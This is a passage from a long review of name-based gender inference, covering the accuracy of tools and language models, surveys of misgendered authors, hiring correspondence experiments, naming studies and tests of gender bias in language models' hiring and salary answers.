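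These differences nearly disappear on a mostly Western sample. Pipal and colleagues also tested the tools on 300 authors cited in political science journals, whose gender a research assistant had looked up in public profiles. Every tool was right for at least 97% of the authors it labelled. Haiku labelled 270 of the 300 and Genderize 229, so here the language model left fewer people out.

Researchers already use language models this way. *Exploring the Role of Women in Hugging Face Organizations* (2025) labelled the gender of users of an AI-sharing website from their name and location, and allowed the answer "Unknown" so that the model wouldn't be right by chance. Several models were about equally accurate in a pilot test, so the researchers chose Gemini 1.5 Pro for its speed and cost.

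### Tools designed to treat women and men equally

*Improving fair name-based prediction of gender in scientific communities* (Guariglia Migliore, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool designed to perform equally well for women and men. The tool looks up the given name in WIPO's dictionary, averages the gender probabilities over all the countries where the name occurs, and assigns a label if the result exceeds a threshold. The average can weight countries equally or by population.

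To choose the threshold, they compared the tool's F1 score for women with its score for men. A ratio of 1 means that the two are equal. These are the results for 929 authors of conference papers on critical infrastructure, such as power grids:

| Tool and setting | F1, women | F1, men | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tool, weighted by population, threshold 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
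| New tool, weighted by population, threshold 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| New tool, countries equal, threshold 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Gender API | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| ChatGPT | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Raising the threshold to 0.99 lowered the men's score to the level of the women's, which did not rise. Accuracy fell by 19 percentage points, largely because many more authors had no label. ChatGPT performed much better for women, although its ratio was below 1.

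Guariglia Migliore and colleagues recommend treating countries equally and using a low threshold, which balances fairness against accuracy. With this setting, the new tool's ratio did not differ significantly from Gender API's or ChatGPT's, either here or among 1,000 authors of papers on energy. In the energy sample, the new tool had the highest accuracy, 85% against 78% for ChatGPT. But this measure counts a missing label as correct when the human checkers couldn't determine the author's gender. Among the authors whose gender they could determine, ChatGPT was right for 93% and the new tool for 87%.

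Equal F1 scores are also a questionable goal when one group is much larger. Suppose a tool labels 200 women and 800 men and mislabels 5% of each group. It gets 10 women and 40 men wrong, so 40 of the 230 people it labels as women are men. Its F1 score is 0.88 for women and 0.97 for men, a ratio of 0.91, even though women and men are equally likely to be mislabeled. The infrastructure sample had five men for every woman. To reach a ratio of 1 there, a tool has to mislabel or fail to label men at a higher rate than women.

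## Surveys of the people who are misclassified

In *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023) surveyed authors who had published in sociology, economics or communication journals. They emailed 139,882 addresses, and 19,924 people took the survey. It asked people to state their own gender, with the options man, woman, non-binary and self-describe, whereas the marathon results recorded only whether a runner finished in the women's or the men's category. A separate question asked whether the author was transgender, because some non-binary people consider themselves transgender and others don't. The survey also covered race, sexuality, disability and past name changes.

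The researchers then ran the authors' published names through four tools and compared each label with the author's own answer. The gender package for the programming language R had the lowest overall error rate, at 4.4%, and Genderize had a rate of 4.6%. All four tools showed the same general pattern, so Lockhart and colleagues focus on Genderize, the most popular.

### Who gets the wrong label

Genderize mislabelled women 3.5 times as often as men. It mislabelled every non-binary person, since it has only two labels to give. In this table, the rates for men and women and the approximate counts follow from that ratio and the overall error:

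| Stated gender | People labelled | Share mislabelled | People mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 10,656 | about 2% | about 200 |
| Woman | 7,540 | about 7% | about 500 |
| Non-binary | 150 | 100% | 150 |

(The article's text gives 139 non-binary people and its chart gives 150.)

Non-binary people make up less than 1% of this sample but account for about a sixth of the errors. Most tests of these tools leave them out, which here would lower the overall error rate from 4.6% to about 3.8%.

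The differences within the sample are much larger than the overall gap between men and women. Genderize mislabelled 43% of Chinese women and 13% of Chinese men. Chinese authors were about 5% of the people it labelled, but these rates imply they account for nearly a third of its mistakes. Women were 76% of the mislabelled Chinese authors and 88% of the mislabelled Vietnamese authors, but only 46% of the mislabelled Japanese authors. A correction that assumed the same bias for all Asian names would be wrong for some of them.

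Part of the Vietnamese result may come from how the researchers prepared the names. They used a middle name only when the given name was an initial, so for a woman with the middle name Thị, they would usually have discarded the clearest sign of her gender.

Requiring 99% confidence did not remove these inequalities. Lockhart and colleagues repeated the analysis with that threshold and still found substantial differences between groups.

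### How the errors overlap

Genderize mislabelled 57% of transgender respondents, mostly because it has no label for non-binary people. Of the transgender respondents it mislabelled, 92% were also non-binary, so it could not have labelled them correctly whatever their names were.

Genderize labelled 97 transgender people, about 51 of them non-binary, and got about 55 wrong. Counting every non-binary person as mislabelled leaves roughly 4 mistakes among the other 46, or 9%. The reported rate for transgender men is 8%, about four times the rate for men in general, but it can't represent more than three or four people, so the true difference could be much larger or smaller.

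The overlap also affects groups with no obvious connection to names. Non-binary people made up 60% of the mislabelled people with disabilities and 52% of the mislabelled gay people. If a researcher compared error rates by disability alone, much of the gap would come from the larger share of non-binary people among disabled respondents.

Even among cisgender people, whose gender matches the sex recorded at their birth, Genderize mislabelled those with disabilities 60% more often than those without. Lockhart and colleagues don't know why.

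### People who changed their given name

Among people who had changed their first name, Genderize mislabelled 1% of men, 9% of women and 69% of transgender people of any gender. The rates for men and women are close to those for all men and women in the sample, so there is little sign that changing a name by itself makes the label less reliable.

The 69% error rate is probably another result of the overlap. Genderize was wrong about 9% of transgender people who were not non-binary. If that rate also held for those in this group who had changed their names, about two-thirds of all the transgender name-changers would have to be non-binary to produce a rate of 69%. That seems plausible, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it.

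A table can also label a new name correctly. Nearly every tool will label a transgender woman who renames herself Anna as female, which may be why the error rate is fairly low for transgender people who are not non-binary. Other people choose a gender-neutral name, which a tool can't use to infer their gender. Gautam and colleagues cite a survey in which half of the gender-nonconforming people who had changed their name picked one. If an earlier article still has an author's old name on it, a tool applied to that article will label the old name.

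### Who is missing from the survey

Only 14% of the invited authors responded. The survey was unpaid and not anonymous, so people who were especially interested in the subject or especially trusted the researchers may be overrepresented. Lockhart and colleagues expect the overall error rate to differ in other populations but think the rates for subgroups, such as Chinese women, are more likely to hold. This is reasonable for subgroups with hundreds of respondents, but less so for the 97 transgender respondents.

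The analysis also left out everyone Genderize couldn't label, so the 43% error rate for Chinese women covers only those whose names it did label. At least 1,157 Chinese authors took the survey, since that many appear in a parallel analysis of race. Only 968 appear in the analysis of gender, so at least 16% are missing, compared with about 3% of white authors. Some may have skipped the gender question, but probably most had names that Genderize couldn't label.

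Genderize also looked names up under the country of each author's institution, which would be the wrong country for an Italian Andrea working in Germany.

Gautam and colleagues point out that a survey of people who write for English-language social science journals reveals little about other groups, such as the users of an Indian website. One check from outside academia gives a similar overall result. *Inferring Mobility of Care Travel Behavior From Transit Origin-Destination Data* (2022) compares labels based on first names with the stated gender of about 4,000 public transport riders in Washington. The labels were right for 94% of all riders and about 87% of those with Black or Asian names.

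### Men and women who get the other label

Non-binary and transgender people face the highest error rates, but most of the people these tools mislabel are neither. Genderize misclassified roughly 845 authors, and about 690 of them, or four in five, were men and women who were not transgender. Some presumably have names that are more common for the other gender, like a man called Leslie, and many have romanised Chinese names.

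There seems to be no survey of how people experience being assigned the wrong gender by a name lookup. The closest evidence is two surveys of Twitter (now X) users whose gender the platform had inferred. The company says it bases the label on a user's "profile and activity". That may include names, but the method is secret, so the error rates can't be attributed to names. The surveys are more useful for learning what users thought of being labelled.

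The first survey was a pilot, *A little bird told me your gender* (Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues, 2021). It recruited 109 people through Twitter and asked them to look up the gender Twitter had assigned them in their settings. The label was wrong for 19%. The researchers had predicted that Twitter would mislabel gay men as women more often than it did straight men, and they considered this confirmed because the label was wrong for 6 of 24 gay men and 2 of 25 straight men. But a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. Most respondents also couldn't remember whether they had told Twitter their gender, so some of the labels may have been their own answers rather than inferences.

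*User perceptions of misgendering algorithms* (Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 1,523 paid participants, mostly from Europe and Africa. Among those who had not given X a gender, X's label was wrong for 13% of women and 7% of men. It was wrong for about 6% of cisgender users and 40% of the others. Straight users had fewer errors than the rest, but sexual orientation made no significant difference once the analysis accounted for gender expression. With Genderize, too, much of the apparent effect of one trait came from its overlap with another.

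About a quarter of the participants were neutral on whether Twitter should assume their gender. Of those who took a side, about three-quarters said it should not.

The researchers also asked how users felt about being unable to remove the label, and coded the replies from very negative to very positive. For users with a wrong label, the odds of a more positive reply were 0.32 times those of other users. If half of the correctly labelled users replied above a given point on the scale, about 24% of the mislabelled users would. For the question of whether Twitter should assume a gender at all, the ratio was 0.63, and the reported standard error is consistent with values from about 0.41 to 0.96.

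These ratios don't show how much the wrong label contributed to the resentment. The model adjusted for sex, sexual orientation and age, but not for whether users were cisgender. Nearly half of the mislabelled users were not cisgender, and they may have disliked gender inference before they saw their own label.

The written comments give some idea of how cisgender people react. One user wrote "I'm not transgender so this doesn't bother me" but expected that a wrong label could hurt someone who was. Twitter had labelled another user male. She suspected this was because she posted about research and politics, and she found that almost sexist. Her complaint is about stereotypes of behaviour, so it wouldn't apply in the same way to a label based on a name. But a letter addressed to "Ms" might still remind a man called Leslie of being teased at school. Lockhart and colleagues note that cisgender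 people have long bullied one another by deliberate misgendering, but nobody appears to have measured whether an automatic mistake feels similar.

### Misgendering and distress

Evidence on the psychological effects of misgendering comes mainly from surveys of transgender and non-binary people. *Minority stressors and their associations with severe psychological distress among gender-diverse people* combines two surveys of 363 people with an average age of 22. It compares rejection by family, threats of harm, and identity invalidation, which includes misgendering. Each was associated with distress when considered alone, but only identity invalidation remained associated with it when all three were considered together.

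A much larger study deals with names in official records. *Gender-concordant identity documents and mental health among transgender adults in the USA* covers 22,286 people who lived at least part-time in a gender different from the one assigned to them at birth. It measures distress on a scale from 0 to 24:

| Identity documents with the person's preferred name and gender | Average distress score |
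|---|---|
| None | 12.2 |
| Some | 9.7 |
| All | 7.0 |

People with matching documents also reported fewer suicidal thoughts and attempts in the past year. Their distress remained lower after the researchers adjusted for income, family support, medical transition and several other differences.

Both studies collected data at a single point in time, so they can't establish cause. Matching documents may spare people distressing encounters with officials, but people who are less distressed may also find it easier to complete the paperwork. Neither study isolates the effect of an automated label. People may never learn of a wrong label in a research dataset, whereas a wrong name on a driving licence can repeatedly expose them to strangers.

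*MisgenderMender* (2024) reports a survey of 33 gender-diverse people, recruited partly through groups for queer scientists. Most had encountered misgendering on social media, and about a quarter had encountered it in AI-generated content. A few also mentioned journal publications and website profiles, where a writer might well have guessed someone's gender from their name. The sample is too small and unusual to show how common these experiences are.

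### Is a machine's mistake worse than a person's?

Lockhart and colleagues write that people consider misgendering more harmful when an algorithm does it. They cite *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism* (2018), for which Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 transgender people. Seven thought a machine's mistake would be worse than a person's, three thought it would be the same, and three thought it would be better. The interviewees were mostly imagining future systems that judge people by their face, body or voice, so their answers are weak evidence for a general claim and even weaker evidence for a claim about names.

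Some of the seven explained that a machine would add to the misgendering they already faced. Others said that they could correct a person but not a program, or that a computer's classification would seem more objective and so hurt more. One expected to feel worse because a whole team must have built the software that made the mistake.

Those who thought it would be better gave as their reasons that a machine has no intentions and that they would blame a stupid design. One of the three who saw no difference reasoned that a person is responsible for the design either way.

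In *Decoding faces*, Beretta, Voto and Rozera (2024) had a face-recognition program deliberately misgender people during an online survey. Many participants strongly agreed that a machine's mistake was worse than a person's, but almost as many thought it was better or no different. People who agreed that it was worse also tended to agree that it was better. This suggests that some participants misunderstood the questions or agreed with whatever they read, although the researchers interpreted it as consistency. They describe the findings as preliminary.

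A name lookup might feel different from either of these. It doesn't judge anyone's body, which removes one source of hurt. But someone who has chosen a name to express their gender may take a wrong label as a sign that the choice failed. The objection that a person can't correct a program applies at least as strongly to name lookups, because most people never find out that they have been labelled.

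### Objections that don't depend on distress

If a researcher infers the gender of 100,000 authors and publishes only a percentage, hardly any of them will know they were classified. Surveys of distress can't detect harm in this case, but critics still think the practice may be wrong.

Lockhart and colleagues argue that assigning people a gender denies them a say in how they are categorised, especially if they use initials or an androgynous name to avoid it. They appeal to respect for persons, a principle in the Belmont Report, the US ethics guidelines for research on human subjects. Gautam and colleagues similarly argue that a wrong label fails to show people the respect they are owed, and that systems with only two labels treat non-binary people as if they did not exist. Both groups also worry that such systems reinforce the belief that everyone is visibly and permanently a man or a woman.

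The last claim is about what people come to believe, so an experiment could test it, for instance by showing readers statistics with and without a non-binary category. The claim about respect is moral, so evidence that nobody felt hurt wouldn't refute it.

The argument from respect also applies to correct labels. If a woman publishes as "J. Smith" so that reviewers won't consider her gender, and a tool correctly infers it, she has as much reason to object as someone the tool misclassifies. Some X users similarly called the inference an invasion of privacy, whether or not the label was right.

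The usual reply is that the benefits can outweigh the harm. Gautam and colleagues quote a researcher who inferred authors' gender from their names to study gaps in publishing, and who accepted some misgendering in order to reveal those gaps. The strength of this argument depends partly on whether the researcher could have asked people instead, and on what happens to the individual labels afterwards. Lockhart and colleagues, who criticize the practice, still accept some uses, mainly estimates for whole groups and studies of how others perceive a name.

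## Experiments on how people treat a name

The name is often the only clue to an applicant's gender in a job application, so researchers can change the gender an employer perceives by changing the name. In a correspondence experiment, they send invented applications to real job advertisements, give each a man's or a woman's name at random, and compare how often employers reply. Some researchers send applications that are identical except for the name. Others also randomise the education and work history, so that these are the same on average for both sexes. Researchers now test language models in a similar way.

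The gap in replies measures the effect of perceived gender. The applicants are fictitious, so they have no self-reported gender, and their qualifications can't explain the gap because the researchers control them.

The employer does have to read the name as intended. Suppose employers take a name for the intended gender with probability $q$ and for the other gender the rest of the time. If they would reply to a share $C_W$ of the applicants they believe to be women and a share $C_M$ of those they believe to be men, the measured gap is

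$$[qC_W+(1-q)C_M]-[qC_M+(1-q)C_W]=(2q-1)(C_W-C_M)$$

The experiment measures the whole gap if $q$ is 1 and none of it if $q$ is 0.5. At 0.72, about the accuracy of Du and Zhang's model on Chinese names in Pinyin, a real gap of 10 percentage points would be measured as 4.4. Researchers avoid this by using strongly gendered names, so their results apply less well to applicants with ambiguous names such as Kim. A woman whose gender employers can't tell from her name would face less bias at a firm that prefers men, but would also have less of an advantage at a firm that prefers women.

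### Large American employers

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 very large companies. Each job received up to eight applications, half with distinctively Black names and half with distinctively white ones, and each application had a 50% chance of having a woman's name. Employers contacted about 24% of the applicants within 30 days.

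Men and women did about equally well on average, differing by 0.02 percentage points. The experiment was large enough to rule out an average gap of more than about 0.6 points in either direction. By comparison, a Black name lowered an applicant's chances by 2.1 points. Kline and colleagues note that earlier experiments in the United States and elsewhere also found mixed or zero average effects of sex.

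But some firms favoured men and others favoured women. Measuring how much firms differ takes some care. Each firm received about 774 applications on average, so chance alone would produce gaps of roughly 3 points even at firms that treated everyone alike. Kline and colleagues therefore subtracted the noise:

$$\text{variance of true gaps}\approx\text{variance of measured gaps}-\text{average squared standard error}$$

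The square root of the result, the standard deviation of the true gaps, was 2.7 points. Another method gave 2.9 points. It checked whether a firm's gap in one wave of applications recurred in the others, which a gap due to chance wouldn't do.

The fifth of firms that discriminated most by gender accounted for nearly 60% of the replies lost to gender discrimination. Industry explained about half of the variation between firms. Clothing shops tended to favour women, and wholesalers of durable goods tended less strongly to favour men. Kline and colleagues could confidently identify only one firm as discriminating by gender, a clothing retailer that favoured women.

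The effect of a woman's name also seemed to depend on race. It raised the contact rate by 0.7 points for applicants with white names and lowered it by 0.7 points for those with Black names. The gap between these two effects was clearly different from zero, although neither effect was on its own.

Names can signal class as well as gender and race. If recruiters associate one woman's name with richer parents than another's, a gap in contact rates between the two names may partly reflect class. Kline and colleagues used 19 first names for each combination of race and sex, and found no significant differences in contact rates among the names within a group. This suggests that the names worked mainly as signals of race and gender, although with about 1,100 applications per first name, the study could have missed small differences.

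The experiment covers only employers' first replies to applicants for entry-level jobs at very large firms. An employer could contact men and women equally often and still favor one group at the interview.

### When an applicant contradicts the name

Some applicants tell employers that their gender isn't the one their name suggests. Eames (2024), in *Taryn versus Taryn (she/her) versus Taryn (they/them)*, sent 3,985 pairs of résumés to employers in six US cities. The two names in each pair implied the same sex, and one résumé, chosen at random, listed pronouns under the name. Listing "they/them" lowered the rate of positive replies by about 5.4 percentage points compared with listing no pronouns. Listing pronouns that matched the name lowered it by less than 2 points, a difference that may be due to chance. Eames estimates that at least two-thirds of the "they/them" penalty was a response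 to the applicant's nonbinary identity and the rest to listing pronouns at all.

Kline and colleagues had added pronouns to a small share of their applications, and the penalty for "they/them" was only about 1 point. The margin of error runs from a 2.5-point loss to a 0.4-point gain, which excludes a penalty as large as the one Eames found. The two experiments used different employers and took place at different times, and either difference could explain the discrepancy.

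The name still matters when an applicant states a nonbinary identity. Eames (2025), in *How Does the Intersection of Sex and Nonbinary Gender Identity Affect Hiring*, found that employers penalised "they/them" applicants with women's names in male-dominated occupations and those with men's names in female-dominated occupations. Applicants who don't list pronouns face the same pattern.

Eames also describes a Swedish experiment by Granberg and colleagues (2020), in which applicants mentioned in their cover letters that they had changed their name. For some, the old and new names implied different sexes, so an employer would infer that the applicant was transgender. These applicants received positive replies at a rate 6 percentage points lower than applicants whose two names implied the same sex. This is a good comparison because both groups disclosed a name change.

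The economists Heckman and Siegelman (1993) pointed out that such gaps are hard to interpret because they can appear, in either direction, even when an employer rates the two groups equally on average. Employers have to guess at qualities that a résumé doesn't show. Suppose these qualities have the same average in both groups, but the standard deviation is 1.5 times as large in the second. If applicants must be at least one of the first group's standard deviations above average to get a reply, 16% of the first group and 25% of the second will qualify. If the bar is one such standard deviation below average, 84% and 75% will qualify.

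Eames's estimate for "they/them" remained after a statistical correction for this problem. The Swedish result remained only when Granberg and colleagues compared transgender applicants with applicants of the majority gender in male-dominated or female-dominated occupations. The problem makes it harder to tell why employers responded differently, but the name or pronoun still affected their replies. Kline and colleagues point out that US law prohibits employers from treating applicants differently because of their perceived sex, whatever the motive.

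### Boys with names usually given to girls

Experimenters can assign a name to an invented applicant but not to a child, so research on people who live with an unexpected name has to compare families that chose different names. In *Boys Named Sue*, Figlio (2004) used the records of a large Florida school district from 1996 to 2000. Just under 2% of the boys had a name that parents gave more often to girls, such as Taylor, Alexis or Courtney. From third to fifth grade, these boys were about as likely as other boys to be suspended for five days or more. In sixth grade, when pupils moved to middle school, they were about one-third more likely than other boys to be suspended for that long.

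The increase came from Black boys. Those with such names were 4 percentage points more likely than Black boys in general to receive a long suspension in sixth grade, while white boys with such names did not differ from other white boys. Having female namesakes also seemed to matter. Between fifth and sixth grade, the suspension rate rose by 6 points for Black boys who shared their name with no girl at their school, and by 16 points for those who shared it with at least one. The largest rise, 32 points, was for boys with three or more female namesakes in their own grade, but there were only six such boys.

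Figlio had expected a change at this age because boys become more aware of their sexuality and meet new, older schoolmates. He used the names to predict which classes would be more disrupted, so that he could estimate how disruption affects the other pupils. He did not claim that the names caused the behaviour. He estimated that one more disruptive child in a class of 30 lowered classmates' mathematics scores by about two percentile points.

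The timing of the change in behavior is the best evidence that the names themselves mattered. Boys with girls' names behaved like other boys until sixth grade, and their elementary school mathematics scores were also similar (the 42nd national percentile for Black boys with such names, against the 40th for other Black boys). Parents who choose an unusual name may differ in other ways, but it isn't obvious why those differences would first show up at age eleven or twelve.

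If teasing about a girl's name leads to fights, it is unclear why white boys were not affected. In one of Figlio's regressions, sixth-grade classes with more non-Black boys with girls' names even had fewer long suspensions. School staff also decide whom to suspend, so a higher rate could come partly from how they treated these boys, and the records can't separate that from the boys' behavior.

### Women judges with masculine names

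A woman may benefit from a masculine name in a profession that men dominate. Coffey and McLaughlin (2009), in *Do Masculine Names Help Female Lawyers Become Judges?*, call this the Portia hypothesis, after the Shakespeare heroine who disguises herself as a man to argue in court. They scored each name by the share of South Carolina's registered voters with that name who are men. Carolyn scores 0.003, Kerry 0.502 and Bruce 0.993. The state's 52 female judges averaged 0.084, compared with 0.026 for its 1.25 million female voters.

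They then converted the difference into a woman's chance of becoming a judge, using Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{judge}\mid\text{name})=P(\text{judge})\times\frac{\text{density of the name's score among female judges}}{\text{density of the name's score among female voters}}$$

All the probabilities here are for women, starting from 52 in 1.25 million, or about 1 in 24,000. Coffey and McLaughlin estimate that, compared with being named Sue, being named Kelly raises a woman's chance by about 5%, being named Cameron triples it, and being named Bruce multiplies it by five.

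The last two figures depend on very few people. Four judges, named Bruce, Barney, Cameron and Dale, account for the whole difference in averages. The other 48 have an average score of about 0.019, lower than the average for female voters. In a test based on ranks, which gives extreme names less weight, there is still a difference that chance would produce only about 2% of the time. But many of the names behind that result aren't masculine in any ordinary sense. About 29% of the judges (15 of 52) score above 0.007, compared with about 15% of female voters, and seven of those 15 judges have names such as Carmen, Jean and Jocelyn.

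Comparing judges with voters is also a problem because most voters never studied law, so the difference may have arisen well before anyone chose a judge. Wealthier families may be more likely both to give a daughter a name like Cameron and to send her to law school. Coffey and McLaughlin had no data on family wealth. They checked whether women in richer counties had more masculine names and found no sign of it, but they acknowledge that county averages are too coarse to rule it out.

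It is also unclear how a masculine name would help. Lawmakers elect most of South Carolina's state judges, and they would normally know whether a candidate is a woman. Voters elect probate judges and seem more likely to mistake a candidate's gender, yet female probate judges had less masculine names than other female state judges. That difference could be due to chance. A masculine name might still help earlier in a career, when someone reads a job application or a legal brief, or because male colleagues feel more at ease with a woman called George. Coffey and McLaughlin caution that their evidence isn't conclusive.

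Using survey responses from 1,000 South Carolina lawyers, Coffey later found that the women with more masculine names earned more, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Study finds manly names useful in law* (2009). Coffey's study was unpublished at the time, and family background could explain its result too.

### Efforts to cite and choose more women

Readers also use names to identify women they want to support. In *The Legibility Gap* (August 2026), Wang and colleagues tested whether this support misses women whose names lose their gender cues in romanisation.

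Wang and colleagues' first study concerns citation diversity statements, in which authors report the estimated gender balance of the people they cite, usually calculated with an automated tool. They compared 216 papers that included a statement with 432 from the same journals that did not, matching the papers on field, region, team size and the first author's inferred gender. They then ran the names of each cited work's first and last authors through the program gender-guesser, which identifies a gender for around 90% of English and Italian names but only about 10% of Chinese and Korean ones.

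In papers with a statement, 30.8% of the cited names were women's, compared with 23.8% in papers without one. After adjustment for other differences between the papers, the share of names the program couldn't classify was 8.6 percentage points lower in papers with a statement, while the share of men's names was about the same. The share of English names was 6.1 points higher, and the share of Chinese names was 3.2 points lower.

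Wang and colleagues conclude that women with unreadable names received fewer citations in these papers. The data don't establish this, because nobody knows how many of the unreadable names belong to women. The outcome is also a share of citations, not a count, and papers with a statement cited about 81 works on average, compared with 54 in the others. If unreadable names made up, say, 25% of the shorter list and 16.4% of the longer one, both would contain about 13 such names.

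Another possible explanation for the pattern by origin is that authors who write diversity statements cite more English-speaking researchers, perhaps because of their subject. Hispanic names lost 1.0 point and Italian names lost 0.6, even though the program can read Italian names as well as English ones. The Italian figure may be chance.

The other two studies are preregistered experiments with 2,250 participants in total. Participants chose academics to feature in a real Facebook advertisement. Each academic's card showed a romanised first name, a field, research interests, titles and the institution that granted the latest degree. Participants first picked six people. A random half then learned what percentage of their picks were women, while the rest received only other information, such as the percentage who worked in the sciences. Everyone then picked a seventh person.

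The first experiment had 750 American participants. Each saw 24 men and 6 women from Britain, Italy, Germany, China, South Korea and Thailand. The second recruited 1,500 people in equal numbers from China, South Korea, Italy and Germany, of whom 1,443 finished. They saw one woman and five men from each of those four countries. The table shows how often the seventh pick was a woman from each region:

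| Participants | Woman chosen | Not told the share of women | Told the share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Western | 10.8% | 21.1% |
| United States | Eastern | 8.2% | 10.8% |
| Italy and Germany | Western | 7.8% | 25.3% |
| Italy and Germany | Eastern | 9.2% | 11.5% |
| China and South Korea | Western | 7.8% | 17.7% |
| China and South Korea | Eastern | 8.1% | 9.0% |

The feedback clearly helped Western women. Its effect on Eastern women was not statistically significant in either experiment, though the American results are compatible with an effect between a loss of about 2 points and a gain of about 7. The difference between the two effects was significant in both experiments, narrowly in the first ($p = 0.035$) and by a wide margin in the second. The feedback also did not lead Chinese and South Korean participants to choose more women from their own country.

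Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the readability of the names and argue that the second experiment rules out unfamiliarity with the culture. The rate at which participants chose Eastern women supports this view. Eastern women made up 2 of the 24 people on each list in the second experiment, so a random pick would choose one 8.3% of the time. Even after the feedback, participants chose them only slightly more often than that, which suggests that most could not tell which of the Eastern academics were women. Participants who had not received the feedback showed no preference for Western women.

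However, the experiments don't isolate the effect of readability, because participants compared women from different countries whose names differed in both readability and origin. People prompted to add a woman might have recognised the Eastern women and still chosen a Western one, perhaps because they expected her to appeal more to a Facebook audience. The instructions asked for scientists of broad public interest and offered a bonus if the participant's list was selected, so participants had a reason to consider other people's tastes as well as their own.

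Recruiting participants in China and South Korea doesn't settle this, because they too saw the names in Latin letters. Participants also had less shared background than the design suggests. Only 39.7% of the sample described themselves as Asian, so at least one in six of the participants from China and South Korea did not.

A direct test would keep the women the same and change only how easily participants can identify their gender. Researchers could add "she" to some of the cards at random, or show Chinese participants some of the Chinese names in characters. If the feedback then helped the Eastern women as much as the Western ones, the cause would be that participants could not tell gender from the Eastern names. Without such a test, this remains the more likely explanation for the experimental results, mainly because participants chose Eastern women at close to the random rate.

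## Experiments on how language models treat a name

A language model can act on a person's gender without being asked to infer it. It writes one word at a time, based on how likely each word is to follow the ones before it. In its training text, "she" follows "Emily" far more often than "he" does, and the job titles, adjectives and salaries that appear near women's names differ somewhat from those near men's. The model learns all these patterns, so if someone asks what salary to offer Emily, her name can shift the figure even though neither the question nor the answer mentions gender.

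The model returns no gender label that could be checked for misclassification, so researchers use the method of the correspondence experiments on employers. They change the name and compare the answers.

### Where the association sits in a model

Most attempts to find the gender of a name inside a model use small, old models such as GPT-2 small, from 2019. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's, and one MLP block, which works on each position separately. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) argues that when the last word before a pronoun gives no hint of gender, attention heads must have carried that information from an earlier word, such as a name. Earlier research had emphasised the MLP blocks.

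*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) examines a group of attention heads that together determine which of two names should come next in a sentence. Only one head, in layer 7, held a significant amount of gender information. This finding doesn't show that the information changes the model's answers.

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, studied a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B. They took requests for emails and letters, added an instruction to sign off with a man's or a woman's name, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover the name's gender from the model's internal numbers. The probe did no better than chance on the model's input. Its accuracy peaked at 71.7% in layer 5 of 28 and was between 61% and 68% in most later layers. A similar probe identified with 98.8% accuracy whether the request used phrasing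 more typical of women or of men.

The lower figure for names may partly reflect the method. The probe used an average over all the words in the request, which dilutes a name much more than a style of phrasing. The names also came from a short list of common names, so the probe may have learned some of them individually instead of finding a general signal for gender. None of this work identifies a part of a current model that engineers could switch off to stop names from affecting its answers.

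### Hired more often, offered less

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) compared names with explicit pronouns as signals of gender, using 120 real résumés from 24 fields. In one experiment, each résumé had one of 25 popular men's names or 25 popular women's names, such as Jacob or Emily. In the other, each had one of 25 unisex names, such as Jordan or Leslie, followed by "she/her", "he/him" or "they/them".

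The prompt gave the model the role of a hiring manager and one of three questions: how qualified the candidate was from 1 to 10, whether to hire them for one of a limited number of places, or how much to pay them. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 (only in the pronoun experiment), Gemini 1.0, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. They are old for an article posted in 2026 because the work began as a 2024 thesis.

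Across all the models, women were about 14% more likely than men with the same résumé to get the job, and they generally received higher ratings. But every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less money on average. The largest gap was Mistral's for consulting jobs, where women were offered 89 cents for every dollar offered to men. Averaged across all fields, the gap was under 3 cents. For Mistral and the smallest Llama 2, the pay differences were about twice as large in the pronoun experiment as in the gendered-name experiment. An explicit pronoun may therefore be a stronger cue than a name for these models, although the two experiments also used different names.

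Gerszberg and colleagues also added an instruction to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion by evaluating everyone fairly. It seems to have backfired on hiring. With gendered names, men's and women's hiring rates differed significantly in two of six models under the plain prompt, and in five with the added instruction. The most extreme result, in which a Llama 2 model hired women up to three times as often as men, also came from one of the prompts meant to reduce bias.

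(The hiring rates and pay gaps are more informative than the study's own bias score, which averages $1-p$ over pairs of genders, where $p$ is the p-value of a test for a difference. A model that treated everyone alike would score about 0.5 on average, and a trivial gap in a large enough sample would score nearly 1.)

### Why studies disagree about who benefits

Studies of pay tend to find that men do better, while several studies of hiring decisions or scores find that women do. Gerszberg and colleagues found gender gaps in opposite directions in the same models with the same résumés, so part of the disagreement between studies must come from what researchers ask the models to do.

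In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries from 2,484 résumés. Each résumé had a man's and a woman's version for each of six ethnic groups, and each model answered once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role. But besides the name, the versions differed in title ("Mr." or "Mrs."/"Ms."), pronouns and descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women.

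To separate these cues, Keita and colleagues also combined the man's name, title and pronouns with the woman's descriptions, and vice versa, in 300 of the résumés. They could no longer include GPT-3.5 because OpenAI had retired it. The table shows how much each change raised the salary estimate; "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| Model | Recruiter: man's name, title and pronouns | Recruiter: masculine descriptions | Senior expert: man's name, title and pronouns | Senior expert: masculine descriptions |
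|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (n.s.) | +1.03% | −0.19% (n.s.) | +1.49% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +0.45% (n.s.) | +1.51% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +1.99% | +1.68% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +0.47% (n.s.) | +2.85% |

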